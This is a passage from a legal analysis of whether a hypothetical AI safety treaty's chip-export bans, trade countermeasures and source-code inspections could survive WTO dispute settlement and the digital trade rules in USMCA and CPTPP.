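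A would still need evidence that withholding these chips made people safer. In July 2026 a panel rejected Türkiye's attempt to justify extra duties on Chinese electric and hybrid cars. Türkiye had not proved that importing the cars would raise carbon dioxide emissions or keep them from falling, according to 第一财经's *胜诉！WTO裁定土耳其电动汽车限制措施违反规则，商务部回应* (2026). WTO members have not yet adopted the report. At both governments' request, they postponed the decision until 17 December, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). C would point out that the draft treaty lets outsiders rent computing power from monitored data centres, and ask why A could not sell chips under similar monitoring.

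Even a necessary measure must satisfy the opening words of Article XX. A government may not apply it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use it as a disguised restriction on trade. Two appeal rulings show how a treaty that favours its members could fail this test.

The first concerned Brazil's ban on imports of retreaded tyres. Mosquitoes that spread dengue breed in the water that collects in waste tyres, and in 2007 the appeal judges accepted that the ban was necessary to protect health. But Brazil had exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban. The judges found the exemption arbitrary because it had nothing to do with health. If A preferred B only because the AI treaty required it, C would argue that this preference was arbitrary too. A's best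 answer is that B's chips are subject to inspection and C's would not be, which is a difference in safety.

The second ruling concerned an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles in essentially the same way as the United States. In 1998 the appeal judges rejected the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that allowed for different programmes of comparable effectiveness. A should therefore negotiate with C in good faith and accept C's controls if they are as strict as the treaty's, even if C stays outside it.

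Governments also invoke the public morals exception in paragraph (a). The United States relied solely on it to defend clean-energy tax credits that rewarded domestic content, arguing that they protected Americans from China's unfair trade practices. In January 2026 a panel found that the credits broke the rules against discrimination, according to ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*. A would be wise to defend its ban on safety grounds.

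### The security exception

Article XXI(b) lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, as long as the action falls into one of these categories:

- (i) it relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or the materials they come from;
- (ii) it relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods for the direct or indirect purpose of supplying a military establishment;
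- (iii) the member takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

The WTO panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first to decide who judges whether these conditions are met. Russia had restricted road and rail traffic from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that invoking Article XXI put its measures beyond review. The panel accepted that "which it considers" could grammatically apply to the three categories as well as to what is necessary. But it rejected that reading because the categories would limit nothing if each government could decide for itself whether it was in one, and because wars and emergencies are facts that an outsider can establish.

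The drafting history supports this reading. In 1947 the American delegate wanted some latitude for security, but not so much that governments could adopt measures "which really have a commercial purpose". He also told Australia that the new article would not be exempt from the rules on complaints. The panel concluded that it must decide objectively whether a measure fits a category. The government keeps most of the discretion to determine its security interests and how to protect them, but it must act in good faith.

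| Case | Measure | Result under the security exception |
|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) | Limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Excused, because an emergency had existed since 2014 |
| *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (2020) | Obstacles to Qatari companies enforcing their rights, and a failure to prosecute broadcast piracy | Emergency found; the obstacles excused, but not the failure to prosecute |
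| US steel and aluminium cases (2022) | Import duties | Not excused, because there was no emergency |
| *US – Origin Marking* (2022) | A rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China" | Not excused, because the situation was not grave enough |

The Saudi case arose under the matching exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. The panel asked only whether each measure could plausibly protect the country from terrorism and extremism, and found no plausible link between that aim and tolerating television piracy. A would pass this part of the test easily. According to Jaffe, no panel has rejected a government's account of its essential security interests, and limiting chips is a plausible way to limit dangerous AI. A would have more difficulty fitting its ban into one of the categories the exception covers. People often compare AI chips to enriched uranium, but chips are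 not fissionable, so the category for fissionable materials does not cover them.

### Whether AI risk is an emergency

The 2019 panel described an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify. *US – Origin Marking* required a situation "of the utmost gravity", amounting to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. The panel did not consider China's repression in Hong Kong, which the United States had cited, enough to meet that standard. Third World Network reported that the panels in the steel cases also found no war or emergency.

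An AI attack that disabled hospitals and power grids in several countries, and left their governments blaming one another, could meet this standard. The *Origin Marking* panel left room for emergencies that do not involve military interests. But the possibility that someone will build superintelligence is a danger from a technology, and it could exist while A and C are on excellent terms. A must also act during the emergency, whereas a treaty meant to prevent a disaster would restrict trade for years before one occurred.

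A's strongest evidence would probably come from the UN. The 2019 panel noted that the General Assembly had recognised the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. A resolution declaring frontier AI a grave threat could support A in the same way, even if it created no obligation under the Charter.

In December 2023, a panel appeared to take a more generous view of security. It ruled that Turkey had no right to retaliate against American steel duties because the United States had imposed them under Article XXI, not as safeguards (temporary protection against a surge of imports). Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkeys Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023) described this as cutting against the 2022 rulings. The decisions are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because a government can act for security reasons without meeting the conditions of Article XXI. A could not,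 therefore, use the Turkish ruling to avoid proving an emergency.

### Whether chips supply a military establishment

Category (ii) has no gravity requirement, and Jaffe considers it the better defence for the American controls. No panel has applied this category, but the 2019 panel indicated that "relating to" requires a close and genuine relationship between the measure and its aim. The legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda proposes considering how likely the goods are to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive they are, and whether the country imposing the control faces military tension.

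The United States has a good argument against China on those factors. The two are military rivals, and Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had acquired Nvidia chips despite the ban. A's argument against C is weaker, because the draft treaty presumes denial for military and civilian buyers alike, on the ground that C is not a party. A can probably rely on category (ii) if the buyer in C is a cloud company with large defence contracts. If the buyer rents computing power to banks and film studios, A would have to show that the chips were likely to end up with C's armed forces.

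A could reply that any large cluster of AI chips has military potential. Czechoslovakia warned against this argument in 1949, saying that practically everything might count as war potential. The warning applies well to AI chips, because the same processor can be used to design a weapon or recommend a film. If potential alone were enough, category (ii) would cover most advanced technology, and the words about supplying a military establishment would add little.

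### Action under the UN Charter

Article XXI(c) is the GATT's own counterpart to Article 103. It allows a member to act "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" to maintain international peace and security. If a binding Security Council decision required all states to stop selling AI chips to C, A could refuse the licence without breaking the GATT, and there would be no conflict for Article 103 to resolve.

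Ordinary AI treaties and Security Council recommendations do not qualify, for the same reasons they fall outside Article 103. WTO members could not easily add AI treaties through an official interpretation, because the words "United Nations Charter" leave little to interpret. Adding a new category would require an amendment.

Paragraph (c) is stricter on A than paragraph (b) in one respect, because it omits the words "which it considers". A panel could therefore decide for itself whether the Council's resolution was binding, whether it covered these chips and whether it was in force when A refused them. If the resolution were disputed, as the restored sanctions on Iran are, the panel would be in the awkward position of siding with some permanent members of the Council against others.

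In other respects paragraph (c) may be more useful than Article 103. If the Council ordered states only to maintain effective export controls on AI chips, Article 103 would be a doubtful defence, because that order would not conflict with approving the sale. Paragraph (c) does not require a conflict, so A could argue that refusing a risky buyer was action "in pursuance of" its duty to control exports, even though the resolution did not name that buyer. C would answer that this lets A use the Charter to justify any refusal. A's reading is better as long as it applied the controls in good faith, since a duty to run a licensing system implies that officials will sometimes refuse a licence.

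Paragraph (c) also avoids the problem of WTO members that do not belong to the UN. Taiwan, for example, accepted paragraph (c) with the rest of the GATT when it joined the WTO, so A could rely on the paragraph to refuse chips to a Taiwanese buyer. Taiwan would have trouble using the paragraph to justify its own trade restrictions, because it has no obligations under the Charter. If it joined an embargo voluntarily, it would need a different exception.

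Paragraph (c) also covers less than Article 103 because it applies only to obligations concerning peace and security, not to the Charter's duties of economic and social cooperation. No panel has interpreted the paragraph yet, because governments have defended their measures under the emergency clause instead.

### Who decides what security requires

The United States rejects the panels' approach. In March 2026 it proposed that WTO members adopt an official interpretation letting each government decide both what is necessary for its security and whether one of the exception's categories applies. A panel would "limit its report" to noting that the government had invoked the exception, according to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*. The United States argued that no member would withdraw a measure it believed essential to its security,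 so litigation was futile and would damage the WTO.

This argument has some practical force. The United States kept its steel duties after losing in 2022, and it stopped the rulings from taking effect by appealing to a body with no sitting judges. But a rule can be worth having even if a powerful state ignores it, because others may comply and third countries can see from a ruling who broke the rules.

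Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* says the United States "stands largely alone" in its hard line, although Russia took a similar one in 2019. China told the 2019 panel that it could review the exception, but only with extreme caution. South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) objects that the American proposal would create a "zone of immunity" for countries powerful enough to label their measures as security. The South Centre is an organisation of developing countries, many of which would be in C's position under an AI treaty.

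In December 2024, the Biden administration had proposed a compromise that would let a country harmed by a security measure bring a non-violation complaint. Such a complaint seeks compensation for the loss of an expected benefit, whether or not the measure is lawful. A could then keep its chip ban, and C could negotiate for lower tariffs on something else or raise its own tariffs by an approved amount. This would suit an AI treaty well, since C could be compensated without trade lawyers having to judge the danger. The 2026 proposal, as IELP Blog quotes it, does not mention the idea.

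An official interpretation needs the support of three quarters of the WTO's members, or 125 of 166, and governments are far from reaching that number. The October 2026 meeting of the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, ended without decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

If the proposal succeeded, A could refuse to sell chips to C without justifying the refusal to a panel. C could use the same freedom to cut off minerals that A needs to make the chips.

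### What selling exceptions does to a security defence

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD could sell certain advanced chips to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The Commerce Department's rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for those chips with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors*, the rule does not contain the fee. The government seems to collect it as a 25 per cent tariff when the foreign-made chips enter the United States for testing before export. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government charges the fee on import.

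Several of the rule's conditions do look like security policy. It excludes the most powerful chips. Exporters must confirm that the buyer will not use the chips for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. Buyers that rent out computing power must guard against unauthorised remote users.

Other conditions look more like industrial policy. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States. The United States could defend this cap as a limit on China's total computing power. It would find it harder to explain how delaying an American customer's order makes a sale to China more dangerous.

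China would argue that charging the buyer 25 per cent more does not make a chip safer. This argument does not defeat the American defence, because panels ask only whether a measure is a plausible means of protecting security, and a government may reasonably sell weaker chips while withholding stronger ones. But such sales make an emergency harder to prove, since a government close to a breakdown in relations would not normally sell sensitive technology to the other side for a share of the price. The defence is stronger under category (ii), because the ban on military use fits its wording.

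A should take this as a warning about its own exceptions. They would strengthen A's case if the Technical Body approved sales to buyers in C who accepted inspection. But if A charged for the exceptions, C would cite the payments as evidence that A's motive for the ban was financial.

### Asking for a waiver

WTO members can also agree to suspend a rule by granting a waiver. They did this for conflict diamonds, which are rough diamonds that rebel groups sell to pay for wars. Under the Kimberley Process, which began in January 2003, participating governments certify their rough diamonds and refuse to trade in them with non-participants. The scheme raised the same questions under Articles I and XI as an AI treaty would if it kept chips from countries outside it.

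Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone requested a WTO waiver for the Kimberley Process in November 2002. The Council for Trade in Goods forwarded the request in February 2003, and the General Council granted it on 15 May. The waiver covered eleven named members, including the United States, and suspended the rules on equal treatment and trade restrictions for measures under the scheme. It applied from 1 January 2003 to the end of 2006, and the General Council then renewed it several times. The EU took part in the scheme without asking for a waiver, so governments did not all agree that they needed one.

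A waiver requires exceptional circumstances and an end date, and members review it annually if it lasts more than a year. It suspends only the provisions it lists. C could still bring a non-violation complaint, because WTO rules allow one even against a measure that complies with a waiver.

If members cannot reach consensus, three quarters of them can grant a waiver by vote, but in practice they decide by consensus, which gives a determined opponent like C a good chance of blocking the request. The diamond waiver had advantages that an AI waiver would lack. The General Assembly had backed the certification scheme, few governments wanted to defend the trade, and a country that stayed outside the scheme did not risk falling behind in a strategic technology.

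A waiver, unlike the AI treaty's priority clause, would nevertheless limit C's rights under the GATT even if C voted against it, because C accepted the waiver procedure when it joined the WTO. If 100 WTO members had joined the AI treaty and all of them voted for the waiver, A would need 25 more votes.

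## Whether a trade panel would apply an AI treaty

If none of the WTO's exceptions covers the refused licence, State A could still argue that the AI treaty required the refusal and that a trade ruling should not penalise A for complying. The panel would have to consider its jurisdiction, the law it may apply and the materials it may use for interpretation.

Jurisdiction is the power to decide a claim. The applicable law is the set of rules that determines whether the claim succeeds, including any defence. A panel with no power to enforce the AI treaty might therefore still accept it as a defence. A panel that rejected the defence might still consult the treaty, but only to work out what a WTO rule means, such as what counts as protecting life or health under GATT Article XX.

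### The limits in the dispute settlement agreement

Panels get their powers from the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994). Article 1 limits them to disputes under the WTO agreements, so B could not ask a panel to rule that A had broken the AI treaty. Under Article 6, WTO members must set up a panel when a complaining state asks for one, unless they all agree not to. A could not block C's case this way, because C would have to agree too.

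Article 7 requires panels to examine a complaint in light of the WTO provisions the parties cite. Under Article 3.2, rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the WTO agreements, and Article 19.2 repeats the rule.

But Article 3.2 also requires adjudicators to use the customary rules of interpretation. One of these, in Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, requires them to consider relevant rules of international law that apply between "the parties". Under Article 11 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, a panel must also assess objectively whether the WTO agreements apply to the matter. No article specifies what a panel should do when another treaty requires what a WTO agreement forbids.

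### Can another treaty be a defence?

Joost Pauwelyn, a former lawyer for the WTO's appeal judges, argued in *How to Win a World Trade Organization Dispute* (2003) that panels can apply international law from outside the WTO agreements, although they can hear only WTO claims. He compared the agreements to a private contract, which takes effect within a legal system and does not have to restate that system's laws. Other international law, he argued, likewise applies alongside the WTO agreements unless members have excluded it. Panels already borrow general rules on matters the agreements omit, such as the burden of proof.

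Pauwelyn read the ban on adding to or diminishing rights as a limit on judges. A panel may not invent obligations, but WTO members can still change their obligations to one another in a separate treaty. A panel that applies such a treaty is giving effect to the states' own decision. He set three conditions for the defence:

- The other treaty must bind both sides of the dispute.
- It must be lawful, which rules out agreements that the WTO prohibits or that reduce a third state's rights.
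- It must prevail over the WTO rule, because of a priority clause or because it is later or more specific.

Two American law professors took the opposing view. Joel Trachtman argued in 1999 that the dispute settlement agreement refers so specifically to WTO law that its drafters cannot have wanted panels to apply anything else. John McGinnis saw the WTO agreements as a complete code, which members can change only through the WTO's own procedures for amendments, interpretations and waivers. On this view, A might still have obligations under an AI treaty, but some other tribunal would have to enforce them.

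The opposing view offers some protection to weaker states. Pauwelyn acknowledged that powerful governments might impose treaties on weaker ones, though he pointed out that this also happens in WTO negotiations. The risk would be real if the United States and China offered weaker states access to chips in return for accepting a priority clause.

Pauwelyn gives the better account of how treaties relate to one another, but the text of the WTO's dispute settlement agreement gives his view less support. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and NAFTA's investment chapter both expressly direct tribunals to apply other rules of international law. The WTO agreement has no such provision. Pauwelyn considered one unnecessary, but WTO adjudicators have since been reluctant to go as far as he proposed.

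### Three rulings

In *EC – Biotech* (2006), the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving genetically modified crops. The European Communities asked the panel to take account of the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Cartagena Protocol. The United States had not ratified the Convention, and none of the three complainants had ratified the Protocol.

The panel held that "the parties" in Article 31(3)(c) means all the parties to the treaty under interpretation, in this case every WTO member. It therefore had no duty to consider either environmental treaty. It left open whether a panel could consider a treaty that bound all the states in a dispute but not the whole WTO. It also accepted that other treaties can help show the ordinary meaning of a word, much as a dictionary does.

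Koskenniemi criticised the panel's approach in his study for the International Law Commission before the final ruling was public. According to *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link*, he rejected the idea that an outside treaty must express the common intentions of all WTO members. He also pointed out the odd consequence that WTO panels would have to consider fewer other treaties as more states joined the organization.

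This is a good criticism, because hardly any treaty has exactly the WTO's membership. But the panel had reason to be cautious. If the meaning of a WTO rule depended on which other treaties the disputing states had signed, the same words could mean different things in different cases. In its agreed conclusions, the International Law Commission called other treaties particularly relevant when parties to the treaty being interpreted have also joined them, but it did not specify whether all the parties must have joined.

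*Mexico – Soft Drinks* (2006) concerned a 20 per cent tax on drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which mainly hurt American corn syrup. Mexico asked the WTO panel to decline the case, saying that the United States had broken NAFTA by restricting Mexican sugar and had then obstructed NAFTA's dispute procedure. The panel refused, and the appeal judges upheld its decision, according to USTR's *Tax Measures on Soft Drinks and Other Beverages*. The judges left open whether some other legal obstacle could ever stop a panel from hearing a case.

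Mexico also relied on GATT Article XX(d), which excuses measures necessary to secure compliance with "laws or regulations". The judges held that this phrase means a government's domestic law, not another state's treaty obligations. They reasoned that panels would otherwise have to decide whether a country had broken NAFTA. *Soda Pop!*, a 2006 blog post, concluded at first glance that the judges had definitively rejected any use of non-WTO law.

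That reading goes too far. Mexico's defence depended on proving that the United States had broken another treaty, which Pauwelyn had already identified as the most controversial kind of defence, but A would need to prove only what the AI treaty required of it. The judges also accepted that "laws or regulations" can include treaty rules that a state has made part of its domestic law, so A could write the AI treaty into national law and invoke Article XX(d).

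This would be of limited help to A, because Article XX(d) covers only the enforcement of laws that are consistent with the GATT. A could not cite the export ban as the law being enforced. It could cite a domestic limit on AI training, but would then have to prove that refusing chips to C helped to enforce that limit.

*Peru – Agricultural Products* (2015) is a larger obstacle to a priority clause. Guatemala challenged Peru's variable duties on imported foods such as sugar and maize. Peru replied that a trade agreement the two countries signed in 2011, which Peru had not ratified, allowed it to keep the duties. The appeal judges rejected Peru's argument that the agreement should change how they interpreted WTO rules. They reasoned that interpreting a rule means finding a meaning common to all members, so it cannot produce a special meaning for two.

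They also considered whether two WTO members can use Article 41 of the Vienna Convention to change their obligations to each other. They concluded that the WTO's specific rules on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements prevail over that general rule. GATT Article XXIV requires the partners in a regional trade agreement to remove barriers on substantially all the trade between them. A treaty that restricts the chip trade does not meet that condition.

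Commentators have disagreed about how far the ruling excludes other treaties. *Interplay between WTO Treaty and Other International Legal* calls it "surprisingly open to other international law" but warns that the ruling could make it hard for the WTO to adapt. The ruling is more open to using other law to interpret WTO rules than to using it as a defence. Because Peru had not ratified its agreement, a later panel could distinguish the case from one about a treaty in force. Still, the judges' reasoning about Article 41 did not depend on ratification.

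### Whether Article 103 would fare better

Suppose the Security Council has ordered all UN members to refuse country C AI chips. Pauwelyn would let A rely on the order before a trade panel, and he cites the Lockerbie cases. The International Court of Justice could rule there only on claims under the Montreal Convention, yet it took account of the Council's resolution 748. The comparison is imperfect, because the Court's statute directs it to apply international law generally.

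There is a stronger case for applying Article 103 than an AI treaty's priority clause, because C accepted Article 103 by joining the UN. But Article 103 might still fail the test in *EC – Biotech*. Some WTO members, including Taiwan and the European Union, do not belong to the UN, so on a strict reading the Charter is not a treaty among all "the parties".

A panel could probably avoid the question of Article 103, since the GATT's security exception already covers action under the Charter to maintain peace. Article 103 would matter on its own only if that exception did not apply, for example if the Charter obligation was to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. If a panel ignored Article 103 in such a case, it would be telling A to stop doing what the Charter required, and Article 103 would require A to disobey the panel.

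### C complains, then B

In C's case over the 50,000 chips, the AI treaty would not affect the panel's jurisdiction. It would also fail as a defence, even on Pauwelyn's view, because C never agreed to it. A would have to rely on a WTO exception.

The treaty could still serve as evidence. In the 1998 shrimp case, the appeal judges used environmental treaties to decide that "exhaustible natural resources" included living creatures, although the United States had not ratified all of them. A could cite the AI treaty to show how many governments considered uncontrolled AI a danger to human life. Article 13 of the WTO's dispute settlement agreement also lets a panel seek information from any relevant source, so the panel could ask the treaty's Technical Body how chips in C might escape monitoring. C would object that the Technical Body was not neutral toward a state outside its system.

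A complaint by B about a shipment that the Technical Body had held up would test the priority clause more directly. A would first argue that B had agreed to take such disputes to the AI treaty's arbitral tribunal. The panel in *India – Autos* (2002) saw some merit in a similar argument about a European promise not to bring a WTO complaint, but found that the promise did not cover the dispute. In *Peru – Agricultural Products*, the appeal judges accepted that members can give up the right to complain, but only when they settle a particular dispute. A trade panel would therefore probably hear B's complaint.

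A would then invoke the priority clause as a defence. Under Pauwelyn's approach, A should win because B accepted the clause, the clause does not reduce C's rights, and the AI treaty is later than the WTO agreements. A decision by the Technical Body would strengthen the defence. Pauwelyn thought panels could most easily respect another treaty when that treaty's own bodies had already ruled on the measure, since the panels would not have to interpret the treaty themselves. His example was the International Labour Organization's call for action against Myanmar over forced labour.

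Under *Peru – Agricultural Products*, however, the panel would probably reject the clause and ask whether a GATT exception covered the delay. A would have a better chance with an exception against B than against C, because B accepted the Technical Body's controls when it joined the treaty and would struggle to argue that they were unnecessary or a disguised restriction on trade.

If A still lost, it could sue B before the AI treaty's tribunal for disregarding the priority clause. That tribunal might rule that B must not use the WTO ruling in its favour, and neither tribunal could overturn the other's decision.

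### Appeals to a body that cannot sit

Even a clear victory for C might have no legal effect. A panel's report becomes binding once WTO members adopt it. They must do so within 60 days unless they all agree not to, but Article 16 prevents them from adopting a report while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body needs three judges for each case. WTO members appoint them by consensus, and the United States has blocked appointments for years, so the body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. A losing government can therefore suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing, a tactic known as "appealing into the void."

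In DS623, the case about US clean-energy tax credits, the panel recommended that the United States withdraw the credits by 1 October 2026, according to Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*. The United States had not disputed that the credits broke WTO rules unless an exception applied. It appealed on 23 February, so the deadline never took effect. Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026) observes that the quality of a legal defence matters less when a government can keep its measure anyway. Brazil has asked WTO members to make a political commitment to stop filing such appeals.

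In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and other WTO members arranged a substitute, agreeing to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. They relied on Article 25, which allows members to choose arbitration and applies the usual rules on compliance and retaliation to the award. The United States has not joined. C could enforce a victory against A if both had joined, or if A chose not to appeal. Otherwise A could appeal, leave the case unfinished and keep its chip ban.

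### What C could win

If the panel ruled against A, it would recommend that A bring its measure into line with WTO rules, but it would not award C damages for the lost order. Once the ruling became binding, A would have a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If A did nothing, C could ask for compensation, which A could refuse. C could then seek permission to retaliate by suspending some of its own WTO obligations to A, usually by raising tariffs.

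C's retaliation must equal the harm that the measure causes, and it must end once A complies. If every stage took the full time the rules allow, C would wait about two and a half years from its first request for consultations before it could retaliate. If its companies would have bought $1.5 billion of chips a year, they would have missed $3.75 billion of purchases by then. C could not retaliate for any of those losses, because arbitrators have counted harm only from the end of the compliance period.

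Measuring the later harm would be hard too. Arbitrators usually estimate how much the complaining state's exports have fallen, but C has lost imports. C might have to claim the extra cost of substitute chips, or the income its companies lost because they could not get chips.

Tariffs might also be a poor way to retaliate, since a tariff on A's chips would hurt C's own buyers. C should first retaliate in trade in goods, where the violation occurred. If that is impracticable or ineffective and the circumstances are serious enough, it may suspend obligations under another WTO agreement. Ecuador won permission to stop protecting European copyrights in a dispute over bananas. C could ask to stop protecting A's patents on chip designs, which would put more pressure on A.

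Weak enforcement would give governments time to build an AI treaty. A could keep refusing chips to C while more states joined, without facing authorised retaliation. Higher tariffs would probably not persuade a government to abandon its controls if it believed the chips could contribute to a catastrophe, so an unenforceable ruling might at least avoid a trade war.

But A would have trouble showing that its policy was lawful. If the panel accepted A's safety defence, C could also appeal, and with no working appeal court, members could not adopt the ruling in A's favour. Other governments could call ordinary protectionism AI safety and escape enforcement by appealing. C might also retaliate without permission. The European Union changed its law in 2021 so that it could retaliate when another government blocked a ruling by appealing. If C did the same, A would argue that Article 23 prohibits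 unilateral retaliation, but would have no working appeal court to prove it in.

Weak enforcement therefore helps powerful states more than AI safety. The United States can absorb retaliation and cut off supplies that others need. A smaller party to the AI treaty could be badly hurt by retaliation or a supply cutoff, so it would benefit more from a binding ruling that its controls were legal.

### Punishing a breach of the AI treaty

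A party might also want to use trade measures against another party. Suppose B secretly trains a model above the treaty's limit, and A responds by raising tariffs on B's cars. The tariffs would normally break WTO rules, but A could call them a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law.

WTO law clearly restricts countermeasures against breaches of the WTO agreements, because Article 23 requires members to use the dispute procedure. Most lawyers think members may not impose trade countermeasures for breaches of other treaties either. Azaria (2022) disputes this in *Trade Countermeasures for Breaches of International Law Outside the WTO*. She argues that members expressly gave up countermeasures for WTO breaches but said nothing about countermeasures for other breaches. She does not think this silence is enough to show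 that more than 160 members agreed to lose one of their main peaceful means of enforcing international law.

The historical evidence is mixed. In 1974 West Germany closed its ports to Icelandic fish and defended this as a countermeasure against Iceland's conduct at sea. Iceland answered that the GATT was concerned only with its own rules, and no other government took a position. In 1982 GATT members promised not to restrict trade for non-economic reasons in ways inconsistent with the GATT. Azaria treats that promise as a response to the economic coercion of the 1980s, but the wording is broad enough to cover countermeasures.

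*Mexico – Soft Drinks* is a more serious difficulty, because A's defence would require a panel to find that B had broken the AI treaty. Azaria argues that a court with power over a claim can also decide any question it must settle to rule on that claim. If another tribunal is already considering the alleged breach, she thinks the panel should wait. Her approach is reasonable, but a panel that followed the 2006 ruling would probably refuse to decide whether B had broken the treaty.

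A could reduce the problem by first getting a ruling against B from the AI treaty's tribunal. The panel would then not have to investigate B's training runs, but it would still have to accept that a countermeasure can excuse a WTO breach. Parties could also agree in the AI treaty that trade sanctions are the penalty for cheating, but a panel might disregard that agreement for the reasons given in *Peru – Agricultural Products*.

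Even on Azaria's view, a countermeasure is lawful only if it meets strict conditions. A must call on B to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. The tariffs must be temporary and proportionate to the harm. A could not impose them once B had stopped the breach and the dispute was before a court that could make binding decisions. A must also show that the breach injured it, which should be easy because parties to an arms-control treaty limit themselves only on condition that the others do the same.

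A countermeasure may target only the state that broke the law. Scher and colleagues suggest using economic sanctions to bring reluctant states into their agreement, but declining to join a treaty is not unlawful. A could therefore justify sanctions on C as a countermeasure only if C had broken some other obligation it owed to A.

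## Digital trade agreements that protect source code and data flows

An AI treaty would also need inspections, and these could violate a trade agreement even if A never refused an export. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires parties to hand over the training code before a large training run. Several digital trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of letting foreign companies sell or use their software.

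Suppose a developer from C wants to train a model in a data centre in A and then sell access to it there. A's law implementing the AI treaty requires an inspector to read the training code first. C has not joined the treaty, but A and C belong to the same digital trade agreement. Whether A may insist on the inspection depends on the wording of that agreement.

### What the clauses ban

Digital trade was one of the new subjects in the agreement that replaced NAFTA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA)*. Article 19.16 bars each government from demanding access to the source code of a program owned by a company or individual from either of the other two countries as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the program, or products containing it, on its territory. The ban also covers any algorithm expressed in the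 code, meaning a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem.

An exception in Article 19.16 allows regulators and courts to order a company to preserve its code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

Article 14.17 of the trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, is an older version. It does not mention algorithms. According to the text in the Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, it covers only "mass-market software or products containing such software", and it excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A government may order a company to change its code to comply with the law, but the article has no general exception that would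 let the government inspect the code to check.

Members could protect some of their own laws from the source-code article by listing them as exceptions, but Public Citizen's *TPP Ecommerce Chapter Analysis* points out that a government had to negotiate each listing. So A could not now add its AI inspection law without the other members' agreement.

### Whether routine inspection is "specific"

The exception in Article 19.16 clearly covers an inquiry into a model that has caused an accident, but less clearly covers a routine check of every powerful model before release. C would argue that "specific" applies to the whole list, so the regulator needs a particular case. A check that every developer must pass is a general condition of sale, which the article bans.

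A could answer that an inspection of one named model is specific. The list mentions inspections separately from enforcement actions, which suggests a regulator does not need to suspect an offence. C has the better argument if A's law makes every developer file its code. A's position improves if the law only lets the regulator demand code, and the regulator does so for identified models and stated reasons, such as a worrying test result.

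Negotiators can settle the point in the trade agreement itself. The European Union's 2023 trade agreement with New Zealand also bans source-code demands, but it preserves regulators' right to see code before or after a sale to check that software complies with the law. Parties to an AI treaty could seek the same wording in their own trade agreements.

Article 19.16 also creates a difficulty for international inspectors. It lets a regulatory body "of a Party" obtain a company's code, but the AI treaty's Technical Body is not such a body, so A's regulator would have to demand the code and supervise any foreign experts who read it. If those experts worked for rival governments, C could still object that the safeguards were inadequate.

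### The inspector's request

The developer from C plans to use its training software on A's territory, and A has made access to the code a condition of that use. The North American wording prohibits this condition. The ban would apply even if the inspector read the code on the developer's own computers, because the article covers access as well as transfer. A would have to show that the inspection was specific.

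The ban would apply less clearly if the developer trained the model abroad and only sold access to it in A. The article prohibits demanding source code as a condition for selling "that software" or a product containing it. Training code produces the model but is not part of it, so A could argue that it was demanding the code of software the developer was not selling. C would reply that this reading lets governments demand a company's most valuable code by regulating what that code produces.

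Under the trans-Pacific wording, A has a simpler defence. Article 14.17 probably does not protect a developer's private training code, because that code is not mass-market software. The article does cover the code of a popular chatbot application, but a safety inspector would usually learn much less from that than from the training code.

| What A demands before giving approval | North American wording | Trans-Pacific wording |
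|---|---|---|
| Training code, for a run in A | Banned unless the inspection is specific | Probably allowed |
| Training code, for a model trained abroad | Arguable | Probably allowed |
| Source code of a chatbot application | Banned unless the inspection is specific | Banned |
| The model's weights | Probably allowed, because weights are not source code | Probably allowed, for the same reason |
| Supervised tests of the model's behaviour | Allowed | Allowed |

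A could therefore learn a good deal about the model without triggering the source-code clause, by testing the model's behaviour, examining its weights, and counting the chips in the data centre. It would need the code mainly to confirm what the developer was about to train and how.

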